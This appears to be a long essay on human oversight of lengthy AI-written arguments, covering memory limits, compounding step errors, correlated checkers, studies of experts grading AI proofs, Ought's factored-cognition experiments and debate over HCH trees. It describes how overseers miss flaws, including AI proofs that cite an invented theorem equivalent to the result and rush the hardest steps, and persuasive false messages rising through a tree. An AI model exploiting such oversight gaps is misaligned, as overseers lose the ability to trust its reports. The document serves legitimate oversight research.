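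The pebble game adds together two burdens that psychologists distinguish: using statements to check a step and remembering others for later. At the most demanding point in the malpractice argument, the reader uses C, D and F to check a step while remembering E. At the most demanding point in a full tree with 1,024 premises, the reader uses three statements and remembers nine others. The reader never has to relate more than three statements at once, which is within the limit of about four that Halford and colleagues found. A person could therefore check every step of a large tree and still lose track of the argument.

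Whether a person can set aside nine results and use them later depends on how well long-term memory keeps them. In the pebble game, a result without a pebble is lost, and the player has to derive it again. In the theory of Akerlof and colleagues, a result is always available to the person who needs it. Human memory seems to lie somewhere between these. The runner SF could remember dozens of digits, but only after months of practice. Interruptions of 15 seconds made students worse at connecting the parts of a text, and working through a second branch takes much longer than that. The second branch may also concern the same people and events as the first, which makes it easier to mix up which facts belong to which branch.

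Unlike pebbles, memories differ in kind. *Conditional reasoning with a spatial content requires visuo-spatial working memory* tested whether "if … then" problems get harder when the part of memory that handles space is kept busy. Forty-two people solved 16 types of problem, with and without tapping out a pattern at the same time. The tapping interfered with problems about where things are, but not with other problems. An overseer may therefore have room in memory for a map of bus routes but not for another legal condition, or the other way round.

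The pebble game also assumes that the player can see the whole argument and choose the best order before starting. Choosing the order is easy for a tree, since the player only has to take the more demanding branch first. When branches share premises, computer scientists know no fast general method for finding the smallest number of pebbles needed. An overseer usually doesn't know the shape of an argument before reading it, and has to take the branches in whatever order the writer chose.

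For these reasons, the pebble count is a poor guide to whether a particular person can follow a particular argument. It is better for comparing two ways of presenting the same argument. An argument with 1,024 premises needs 1,025 pebbles if the writer gives all the evidence first, and 12 if the writer finishes each branch before starting the next. Nothing known about human memory is likely to make the first order less demanding than the second.

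## How small errors add up over a long argument

Even an overseer who goes through the branches of an argument in a good order will sometimes misjudge a step. Suppose they judge each step correctly 99% of the time, and a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake on another. Their chance of judging every step correctly is 0.99 × 0.99 for two steps and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, for 200. To have a 99% chance of getting all 200 right, they could misjudge only about one step in 20,000. Someone reading the 17 million lines of code for the Riemann hypothesis who made, on average, one mistake every 25 million lines would have about an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

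These odds combine two kinds of mistake, rejecting a sound step and accepting a faulty one. If the overseer rejects a sound step, they will probably ask about it, and the answer may correct the mistake. But if they accept a faulty step, nothing prompts them to look at it again. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its steps wrong and the overseer misses one in ten of those. Then one step in 1,000 is an error the overseer misses. The chance that an argument contains no missed errors is 82% at 200 steps and about 50% at 700.

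### What more checkers add

Adding checkers helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If three checkers are each right 99% of the time, at least two of them will be wrong about the same step only about three times in 10,000. Going with the majority therefore raises the chance of judging all 200 steps correctly from 13% to 94%.

Most of this gain disappears if the checkers misunderstand the same things. Suppose each checker is still right on 99% of steps, but half of their mistakes come from a misunderstanding all three share. The majority then gets all 200 steps right only 36% of the time, and using a thousand such checkers could not raise this above 37%. For example, in the false proof that 2 = 1, everyone who believes that any common factor can be cancelled will approve line 5.

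Programmers can design computer checks to be independent. One common test for prime numbers uses a random number and wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four. The chance that a non-prime passes 20 rounds, with a new random number each time, is below one in a trillion. Some philosophers and mathematicians argue that a proof may be no more reliable than methods that don't produce a proof, because the people who write and check proofs make mistakes. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls this the reliability argument.

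Asking one AI system the same question repeatedly doesn't make its answers independent. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI judge called Luna checked each proof eight times, and people then checked a sample. When Luna found no error in any of its eight checks, people still found a substantive error in 7.5% of cases. When Luna reported an error in one of the eight, people found a substantive error in 30%. The paper's figures imply that Luna missed about one flawed proof in 16 on all eight checks. If the checks had been independent, and Luna had missed as many as half of the flawed proofs on each, it would have missed only one in 256 on all eight.

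AI judges are also worse at finding errors in proofs they wrote themselves, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). A check by a different system or a person is therefore likely to be more useful than another check by the same system.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that requiring AI judges to be unanimous makes their approval of a proof more reliable, while a majority vote recognises more of the good proofs. An overseer who fears a hidden flaw would require unanimity and accept that more good proofs will be rejected.

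### Descartes and Hume

René Descartes worried about long arguments in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, from the 1620s. In Rule 7 he imagines someone who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. This person doesn't yet see how A relates to E, and can't work it out without remembering every link. If they leave out even a small one, the chain breaks and the conclusion is no longer certain. Descartes recommends running through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until the person hardly relies on memory and seems to see the whole at once. In Rule 11 he adds that this practice shows how the steps depend on one another and increases how much the mind can take in.

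This may work for five quantities, perhaps because with practice people learn to treat several links as one. It is much less likely to work for 200 steps full of unfamiliar terms. A reader who rereads the chain is also likely to repeat any misunderstanding from the first reading.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Book 1, Part 4, Section 1, David Hume argues that the rules of mathematics are certain but people sometimes misapply them, so we can be only as sure of a result as we are of the person who worked it out. He observes that mathematicians become more confident in a proof each time they go over it, more confident when their friends approve of it, and most confident when scholars everywhere accept it.

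He then argues that a person's estimate of their own reliability is also a judgement that could be wrong, so they should trust the result a little less. The same doubt applies to that correction, and to the next, until no belief remains.

Hume thought that nobody could lose their beliefs this way, because the mind can't keep up such strained reasoning for long. The argument also has a mathematical gap, since endless reductions need not bring confidence down to zero. For example, the product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … never falls below 0.89. And people who are unsure how reliable they are may have underestimated themselves. Neither objection affects Hume's first point, that the chance of a mistake grows with the length of a calculation.

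### Why mathematicians still trust long proofs

*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020) examines this problem in modern mathematics. On the usual view, a proof in a journal is correct if someone could expand it into a formal derivation, in which every step follows a fixed rule. Even a straightforward result about whole numbers can require thousands of steps, and a single wrong one makes the whole derivation invalid. Yet mathematicians can clearly tell whether at least some proofs are correct.

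Part of Avigad's explanation is that mathematicians use a proof's structure to check it, rather than treating every step alike. Someone who knows why every whole number above one factors into primes in only one way can check a similar theorem about complex numbers by looking only at the places where the two cases differ. Mathematicians also divide proofs into lemmas, so a mistake often affects only one part, which they can repair without changing the rest.

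Mathematicians also try to make errors easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein showed a sum with no negative terms for which a computer had given a negative answer. Borwein considered this a good feature of the program, because nobody would believe such an answer. For a similar reason, mathematicians usually state a lemma in the most general form they can prove. If the lemma is false, a more general version gives readers more chances to think of a counterexample.

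There are often several routes to the same result. If each of three routes has a 25% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three fail only one time in 64.

These checks help an overseer from outside the field less. They don't know an earlier proof to compare with the new one, and a wrong answer may not look wrong to them. An AI system could offer three separate arguments for a transit plan, but if all three start from the same forecast of passenger numbers, an error in that forecast would undermine all of them.

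Time and use also help sort good proofs from bad ones. In a study of how mathematicians check correctness, Greiffenhagen writes that publication after peer review is often only the first step, because mathematicians accept results that last and that others can use. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests, on evidence that is anecdotal by its own account, that accepted proofs often have gaps or serious flaws but that the theorem is usually true anyway. If the pattern is real, mathematicians are better at judging what is true than at checking proofs, and an overseer who has only the proof can't rely on that judgment.

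### Confidence in a network of claims

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, offer a mathematical model of how people can become sure of a proof while doubting every step. They treat the proof as a network that links each claim to the claims it relies on. At any moment, an imaginary reader believes each claim to be either true or false. The reader keeps revising these beliefs, and is more likely to believe a claim if they believe the claims linked to it. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time they believe it to be true.

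At each step of an argument, a premise supports the conclusions people draw from it, which is deduction. A plausible conclusion also supports its premises, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. For example, hardly anyone needs a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, but deriving it from a set of axioms gives people a reason to trust the axioms.

A number β sets how strongly linked claims affect each other. It corresponds to an error rate per step of

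ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)).

If β is 0, the links carry no information and ε is one half, while ε falls to 1% when β is about 2.3. Physicists use the same kind of model for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. When a magnet cools below a certain temperature, its atoms suddenly line up throughout. Similarly, in the model of proofs, belief rises sharply once the error rate falls below roughly 10%.

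A proof that reuses its lemmas connects the same two claims by many paths. Support weakens along each path, as Hume's argument suggests, but the number of paths can grow as fast as the support along each one shrinks. Even a second path makes a large difference. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single path of 20 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. If there are two separate paths of ten steps each, and either is enough to establish the result, the chance that both contain an error is only 0.9%.

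Viteri and DeDeo tested the model on 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Most of these proofs form networks of more than 10,000 claims. They also used four texts by people: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's work on conics, Spinoza's *Ethics*, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the main test, the reader starts out leaning towards belief and has a 1% error rate per step. For most of the Coq proofs, belief in the final theorem ended above 99%, so the reader was surer of the theorem than of any one step. The lowest figure was 93%. Wiles's proof reached 94%, partly because he didn't mention every standard result each time he relied on it, which left fewer links in the network.

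The result depends on the network having many paths between claims. The sharp rise can't happen in a chain, or in a tree where each claim has a limited number of branches, because only one path connects any two claims. An AI system that unfolds an argument into a tree so that the overseer never has to look anything up also removes the shared lemmas that could have raised the overseer's confidence.

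Readers also have to balance deduction and abduction. If they rely too heavily on whether conclusions look plausible, any doubt about the final theorem will make them doubt everything it rests on, even if the axioms are good.

The model describes confidence, which can be misplaced. Viteri and DeDeo accept that a proof with an error could make mathematicians just as suddenly certain. They had no set of invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones, so they can't say how often this would happen. Disbelief can spread through a network of claims just as quickly. Real proofs limit this because their claims form tightly linked groups, and a reader can become sure of one group while still doubting the others.

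Viteri and DeDeo quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks mathematicians feel certain because the steps have led them to a new point of view from which the result seems obvious. They can then forget the steps. Someone who checks the steps one at a time may never reach that point of view, and would then have to judge the result by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct.

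### How people judge short arguments

Experts can disagree about whether even a short proof is valid, but the arithmetic assumes that a step is either right or wrong and that a careful reader can usually tell which. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a study that asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then gave people who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. This suggests that many of them accepted a gap that others would not, so asking a second expert might not have settled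 the question.

Mathematicians agree much more about proofs that use standard methods than about unusual ones. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians largely agreed about the typical proofs, which used standard methods. They disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, though they regarded both as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. An overseer can therefore trust expert agreement more when an argument uses standard methods, but many AI-written arguments may not use them.

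Readers also consider who wrote a proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments. Their opinions of the same arguments changed depending on whether the researchers said a mathematician or a student had written them. Experts may fill in a colleague's missing step themselves but expect a student to write it out. It is unclear which standard they would apply to an AI system.

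Outside mathematics, people often don't check whether a reason supports a claim, although they can when asked. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024) cites earlier research by Shaw for this finding. In its own experiment, 249 people in the UK judged whether short arguments about topics such as the death penalty were strong or weak. They made more mistakes when a weak argument supported their own view or a strong one opposed it. In these cases they hesitated no more over wrong answers than over right ones, so an overseer's hesitation may be a poor guide to which steps need rechecking.

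Asking the overseer a separate question about every step should help with the first problem, because it makes them consider each one. It won't help if they don't know what a sound step looks like.

Experts can miss an error for years. A long, technical paper that Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky wrote in the early 1990s relied on a lemma that was false as stated. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used its results without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it himself around 1999–2000, while he was giving lectures and Pierre Deligne, another leading mathematician, was taking notes and checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for everything that depended on the original, and the corrected version appeared in 2006.

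In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument closely if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Everyone in the seminars had the same reasons to trust the paper, so the seminars had not been independent checks. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be* reports that he came to see a mathematician's work as only 5 percent creative insight. He spent much of his later career on proofs that computers can check.

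### People checking AI-written reasoning

For several years, researchers have asked people to check AI-written reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to judge steps in mathematical solutions, using about 800,000 human labels on single steps. They wanted to improve the model, not to measure how well people check long arguments.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured how an answer's length affects how accurately people judge it. They showed 24 professionals 15 AI-written answers to reasoning questions, each 42 to 150 words long. The researchers had given seven of the answers a wrong conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact. According to their statistical model, people spotted the error 25% of the time in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. People recognised correct answers 71% to 81%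 of the time.

There were only seven faulty answers, so each length category has very few questions, and the advantage of medium length could easily come from the questions themselves. The low detection rates are more worrying, because everything a participant needed to find the error was on the screen in 150 words or fewer. But the error was in the link between the reasoning and the conclusion, which people tend not to check unless prompted.

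Judges with training in mathematics do much better on whole proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, 43% of which were judged correct. Judges could decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, and less than 3% of the proofs are marked as uncertain. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that human judges were right 90.4% of the time, so even qualified judges got about one verdict in ten wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best AI models at the time, was right 85.4% of the time.

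Graders have more trouble with research-level mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Pairs of graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and came within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. This is probably better than the weak agreement *NaturalProver* (2022) reported among people judging much earlier AI proofs, though the two papers used different measures. Some second graders marked an answer wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The main graders knew more about their own questions and were less likely to make this mistake.

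First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, arranged a more thorough check. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten research problems. Each solution could be up to 12 pages. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days, and at least two of them refereed each solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Journals usually take half a year or more to review a proof, according to the magazine.

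The referees noticed that the solutions often explained routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest steps. One solution cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero, and handling those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Another solution attributed a theorem to an earlier paper that does not contain it. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the rest of the proof was trivial. An overseer who checked only whether each line followed from the ones before would have had no reason to object.

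The risk in these proofs was therefore concentrated in a few steps, unlike in the simple calculation, where every step is equally likely to be wrong. This would help an overseer who could tell which steps were hard. But the amount of detail in the text was misleading, because the riskiest steps were often explained the least.

The experts still didn't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) looked for proofs in this batch that were clearly sound or clearly flawed. It excluded one system because its proofs had many errors, which left 29 solutions. On 16 of these, the referees either all found a serious flaw or all found the proof essentially flawless. Some disagreements over the rest may have been about citations or style, since the grades also covered easily fixed errors.

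A reviewer who finds no error in a proof may still have been unable to verify it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026 and that also have machine-checked versions. No confirmed error in a main result remains in the assessments. But for one chapter, a specialist found parts of the written proof too compressed to verify, and asked for major revisions without claiming that anything was false. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "verification incomplete" and keep it separate from both approval and rejection. An overseer who could only answer "right" or "wrong" could not report this outcome.

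In another chapter, an early audit raised a serious objection that was later withdrawn. The proof used the probability of failure, written as a letter with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from a PDF dropped the bar, which changed the formula to give the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and ten more reviewers with the same extracted text might well have agreed with it. Correcting the mistake required looking at the original page.

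By October 2026, AI systems were solving most of First Proof's problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third batch, the best system passed nine of ten and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. A proof could pass with small errors if they were easy to correct. The organisers also evaluated the burden of reading a wrong proof.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99% of them correct, so about one paper a day would be wrong. That might be a better record than the existing literature has, but readers of human papers learn which authors and kinds of work to trust. With a single source, they would have to suspect every paper equally. If a new paper relied on 100 of the earlier ones, and their errors were independent, the chance that all 100 were correct would be about 37%.

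## Giving each step to a different person

An overseer who loses track of a long argument could give each step to a different person. A thousand people could check a thousand steps in the time it takes to check one, and none of them would have to remember the other 999. The non-profit Ought tried versions of this between 2018 and 2020.

### Film reviews, one step per judge

Ought's January 2020 experiment used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree, which lays out an argument as a main claim, the subclaims that support it, and the evidence for each subclaim, in this case short quotations from the review. Another expert added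 quotations meant to undermine each step. Experts built trees for false claims too, so judges couldn't assume that a claim was true because it had an argument behind it.

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the tree had subclaims between the main claim and the quotations, and each judge saw one step of the tree. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. Both groups also saw the quotations against their step. None of the judges read the review.

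At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, Ought picked a percentile and a threshold. For example, if four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. A tree passed only if every step in it passed.

Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. The trees had 207 steps at depth 2, about four per tree. The judges made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

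Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the main claim | None | Quotations | Subclaims, each with quotations |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
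| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so judges who saw only the claim were close to guessing. Results were better for the depth-2 trees, which accepted only one false claim in 25 but also rejected more than half of the true ones.

The step from depth 1 to depth 2 matters most for factored cognition, because people don't split the argument until depth 2. Accuracy rose by 0.04, but Ought accepts that its results don't show a real difference. The comparison also slightly favoured depth 2, because people who judged a main claim from its subclaims could see up to 600 characters of text, compared with 400 for people at depth 1. Some of the extra text was standard wording, though.

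Even these modest figures are sensitive to the percentiles and thresholds, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Under three other settings, accuracy at depth 2 ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. Passing a step if the median judge considers it more than 75% likely seems sensible, but that rule gave the lowest figure.

The settings matter so much because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had made the claim up. The best setting at depth 2 corrected for this by using the 1st percentile, so a step failed if its most doubtful judge's estimate was below about 23%. But each tree averaged about 32 judgments, and a single careless one could make the whole tree fail.

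This rule would work badly for longer arguments. True claims with about four steps passed 42% of the time. If the steps passed or failed independently, each one passed about 80% of the time. At that rate, a sound argument of 20 steps would pass only about 1% of the time.

Ought's staff chose the claims and built the trees. They knew the experiment's purpose and picked claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Claims chosen by someone else might have given worse results.

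### Steps that were still too complex

To study the mistakes one by one, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine false claims that passed, individual steps were still too complex for the judges. Judges also overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine, and seven had both problems.

One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually glad to see the film's artistic take on history spread. A judge could accept all four subclaims and still question the claim,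 because they connect the politics and the excitement to the film but not to each other.

This is the same mistake as joining the accurate lists of who played which game and where people played each game. The judges had only one short step to check, in familiar words, but they still had to relate the reviewer's feeling, the political statement, the worldwide distribution and the ban all at once. The opposing expert saw the gap but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review contained no sentence that would show the connection was missing.

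Other steps failed because the relevant context would not fit into them. One false claim, simplified, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". A reader who saw only these quotations could reasonably think the claim more than 60% likely. Someone who had read the whole review would put it below 10%, because the reviewer was mocking immature adults in their twenties, one of whom is a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

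Adding more judges wouldn't have fixed this error, because they would all have seen the same misleading quotation. Simpler language wouldn't have helped either, because the judges knew what "kids" means but couldn't tell how this writer was using it.

Some true claims were also rejected because their evidence depended on context. One critic praises a film by describing scene after scene in which Ruth, a decent woman, puts up with rude and hostile people. In one, she is reading a new book in a bar when a stranger gives away the plot. A reader of the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence conveys it. Indirect evidence like this contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight.

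Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and using larger trees with simpler steps, but it had not tested either idea. Free-form rebuttals would probably have exposed the gap in the argument about China. Larger trees are riskier as long as one failed step is enough to reject the whole argument, because each extra step gives judges another chance to reject something true.

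### Relays and unfinished trees

Ought had started with a harder task, in which people had to find the answer as well as check it. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the first trials in *Solving math problems by relay*. From September to November 2018, volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem.

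The 103 programmers began 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so there weren't enough players to finish many of the unsolved problems. Goldhaber and Evans therefore conclude only that relays are probably less efficient for people with no practice at them.

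The longest relay had 41 players and took almost seven hours of work. It failed because of a bug in one line of code, which was still there when the last player's turn came. Each player could read that line in a few seconds, but to see that it was wrong, they needed to know what it had to do for the rest of the program to work, and their ten-minute turns were too short to find out.

A participant recalled opening some problems to find no clear next step and ten pages of notes, which could take the full ten minutes to read. The participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A relay player can see everything earlier players wrote but has no time to take it in, and a judge of a claim tree has time but sees only one step, so both need someone else to have worked out which small piece is worth doing.

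In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking a solution is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, and that splitting up any interesting task required enormous trees of subtasks.

The new experiments used music reviews. Two experts, one honest and one trying to deceive, read a whole review and gave competing answers. A judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between them. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival replies to each question, and a new judge chose between those replies in the same way. Nobody could lie about what the text contained.

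These trees also became too large. After more than two months, one tree still had no answer, although 22 people had completed or taken on 195 assignments for its 42 subquestions. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the tactics they invented worked only for these rules and reviews. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies full-time.

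### Asking, answering and learning

Rafael Harth, who split the linear algebra proof into seven claims, argues that the problem is more fundamental than inexperience. He grants that people think by breaking problems up. To work out 12 × 17, someone might think of 10 × 17, get 170, then think of 2 × 17, get 34, and add the two. But people come up with such subproblems one at a time, and each depends on what they have learned so far.

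Harth compares a person who thinks alone for a hundred years with the person at the top of an HCH tree, who has perhaps an hour and any number of helpers. The lone thinker can alternate between asking and answering questions millions of times. The person at the top of the tree gets much better answers, but has time for only a few rounds.

Whether good answers can make up for so few rounds depends on how much each answer helps. Harth first argues that answers don't all cover a fixed share of the distance to the solution. One good question nearly solves an easy exercise about complex numbers. Learning what "nilpotent" means is a small step toward solving the exercise about T² + T + I. Asking about known results on primes barely helps a beginner prove the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

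He finds it more plausible that an answer helps in proportion to what the person already understands, because people who understand more ask better questions. If each answer adds a share c of current progress, then progress after t questions is

f(t) = f(t − 1) + c · f(t − 1), so f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ if progress starts at 1.

Suppose c is 0.1 and the person in the tree has time for 20 questions. Their progress reaches 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If the lone thinker gets only a thousandth as much from each question, so that c is 0.0001, they catch up after about 19,000 questions. At five seconds per question, that takes a little over a day, and almost a hundred years remain.

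In this model, HCH can answer any question that one person could answer in the time available with perfect help from helpers below them. At some level of difficulty, a person needs more time than that just to understand the problem, so even perfect helpers aren't enough. The person could ask the helpers which questions to ask, but Harth doubts that this saves much. The best next question depends on earlier answers, so finding it may be about as hard as solving the problem.

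Harth's model is a sketch, and he admits that real progress comes in jumps. His evidence is mostly his own experience. Two of his early essays answered the wrong questions, and he says he would not have realised this without writing them. The model also fixes how much an answer can help, however good it is, even though someone who receives a finished proof from a helper may not need to understand the problem well enough to ask anything else.

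Harth's other objection also applies to checking. Helpers can share what they learn only through text, which the reader has to turn back into understanding. If an answer takes a thousand hours of work, the person who asked gets the answer without all the understanding the helpers gained from that work. A helper may also discover something that matters more to the whole problem than to the question they were given, and leave it out of the reply.

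Text is an especially poor way to pass on concepts that people learn from many examples. The runner SF practised for months before he could turn most digits into familiar running times. Someone who had mastered his system could explain it in a page, but a reader would not learn the skill from that page in half an hour. Similarly, a judge who sees one step gets the definition of a term without the cases from which experts learned to apply it.

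Harth gave 85% odds that Ought would never demonstrate something like a tree of people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook when none of them knew the material and each had at most 30 minutes. Before he worked through the argument, he would have given 50% to 60%. Ought has published no such demonstration, and its later work increasingly used language models in place of human helpers.

The prediction has held so far, but a failure of this kind is weak evidence against HCH. A commenter on Harth's essays had also expected a small group of people to fail without extra tricks. The commenter thought Ought chose very hard tests because a success would have been useful for safety and a failure would not rule the method out. Ought had talked from early on about much larger trees, with software that would split questions automatically and store answers for reuse.

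Stored answers would save a lot of work, as they do for a reader of an argument whose branches share premises. A stronger version of HCH also lets people return to the same helper and include pointers to other helpers in their messages, so someone who needs a missing detail can go back to whoever found it. Harth accepts that this helps with lost context, but not that it answers his other objections. A pointer leads to a helper who understands the concept, but that helper still has to explain it in text.

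### Copies of one person and the staff of a company

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, attacked the whole approach in what he called a rant, warning that it was deliberately one-sided and less kind than his considered opinion. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and said anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people split up thinking tasks. He argues that most bureaucrats are decent and try to help, but their organisations still do poorly because coordinating people is hard and few people can define clean boundaries between their jobs.

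He cites Ought's relay as confirmation. A participant told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, and that one person, usually the same one, would then ignore the notes and solve the problem alone.

Wentworth also points to cases where one person knows the goal and another has the expertise, such as a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law. He expects an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract than the two of them would, even though lawyers and clients have had centuries to learn to work together. An overseer and an expert AI system are in a similar position.

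Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH, replied that companies are the wrong comparison. Economists explain most of the waste in organisations by people's differing interests, which lead employees to hide mistakes, claim credit and bargain. HCH consists of copies of one person, who share the same goals and provide unlimited free labour. Wei Dai asks why that would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

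Wentworth answered that people also need to coordinate because they don't know what others know. He had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had many coordination problems. Another commenter agreed, describing housemates who trusted one another completely but spent hours each week during the Covid pandemic negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The arguments nearly stopped, because the housemates could tell from the price how much an outing mattered to one person and how much the risk mattered to the rest.

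Wei Dai replied that working out such costs is slow for housemates but need not be a serious problem for a tree with free labour. He may be right about effort, but it is less clear that labour helps when nobody thought to ask for the missing information, as with the bug in the relay.

Wentworth also worries about which messages reach the top. Suppose a helper far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each person who reads it may pass it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones would reach the top even if every helper meant well.

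Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a more practical defence. Before anyone played the relay, he predicted that it would take over 50 times as long to solve one of the puzzles as he would alone, so the failure didn't change his mind. He expects AI systems to do better because they are copies. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but the designers of a tree can work out a sophisticated procedure once and give it to every copy. The tree can also be far larger than any company. A tree with two subquestions per question and a hundred levels would contain about 10³⁰ copies.

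Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but added that if so much depends on it, researchers should already be testing it on people. The point about size did not persuade him, because a bureaucracy's problems seem to get worse as it grows.

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams raised the most important objection for checking. The commenter said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and come to understand the whole device in much the same way. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with the laser is to change an algorithm, or to notice that the customer needs something slightly different. Someone who knew only about the laser would never suggest either. A judge who knows only one step has the same difficulty noticing that the step answers the wrong question.

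### Models that learn to split tasks

In all these trials, people had to work out how to split up the work. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained AI models to do it. Models without this training are not good at it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that several of them delegated only occasionally when they had a long document to read, and sometimes passed the original question to their helpers word for word.

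The closest thing to a working HCH tree comes from Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. They trained a single model that can start new copies of itself, give each a subtask and use the results. Every copy begins with an empty memory and can start copies of its own. During training, a copy earns a reward for its own success plus a bonus for the average success of its helpers:

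reward = own success + λ × (share of helpers that succeeded).

If λ is 0.4 and a copy solves its task but only one of its two helpers succeeds, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The bonus depends on the share of helpers that succeed rather than the number, so the model has no reason to start helpers just to collect bonuses.

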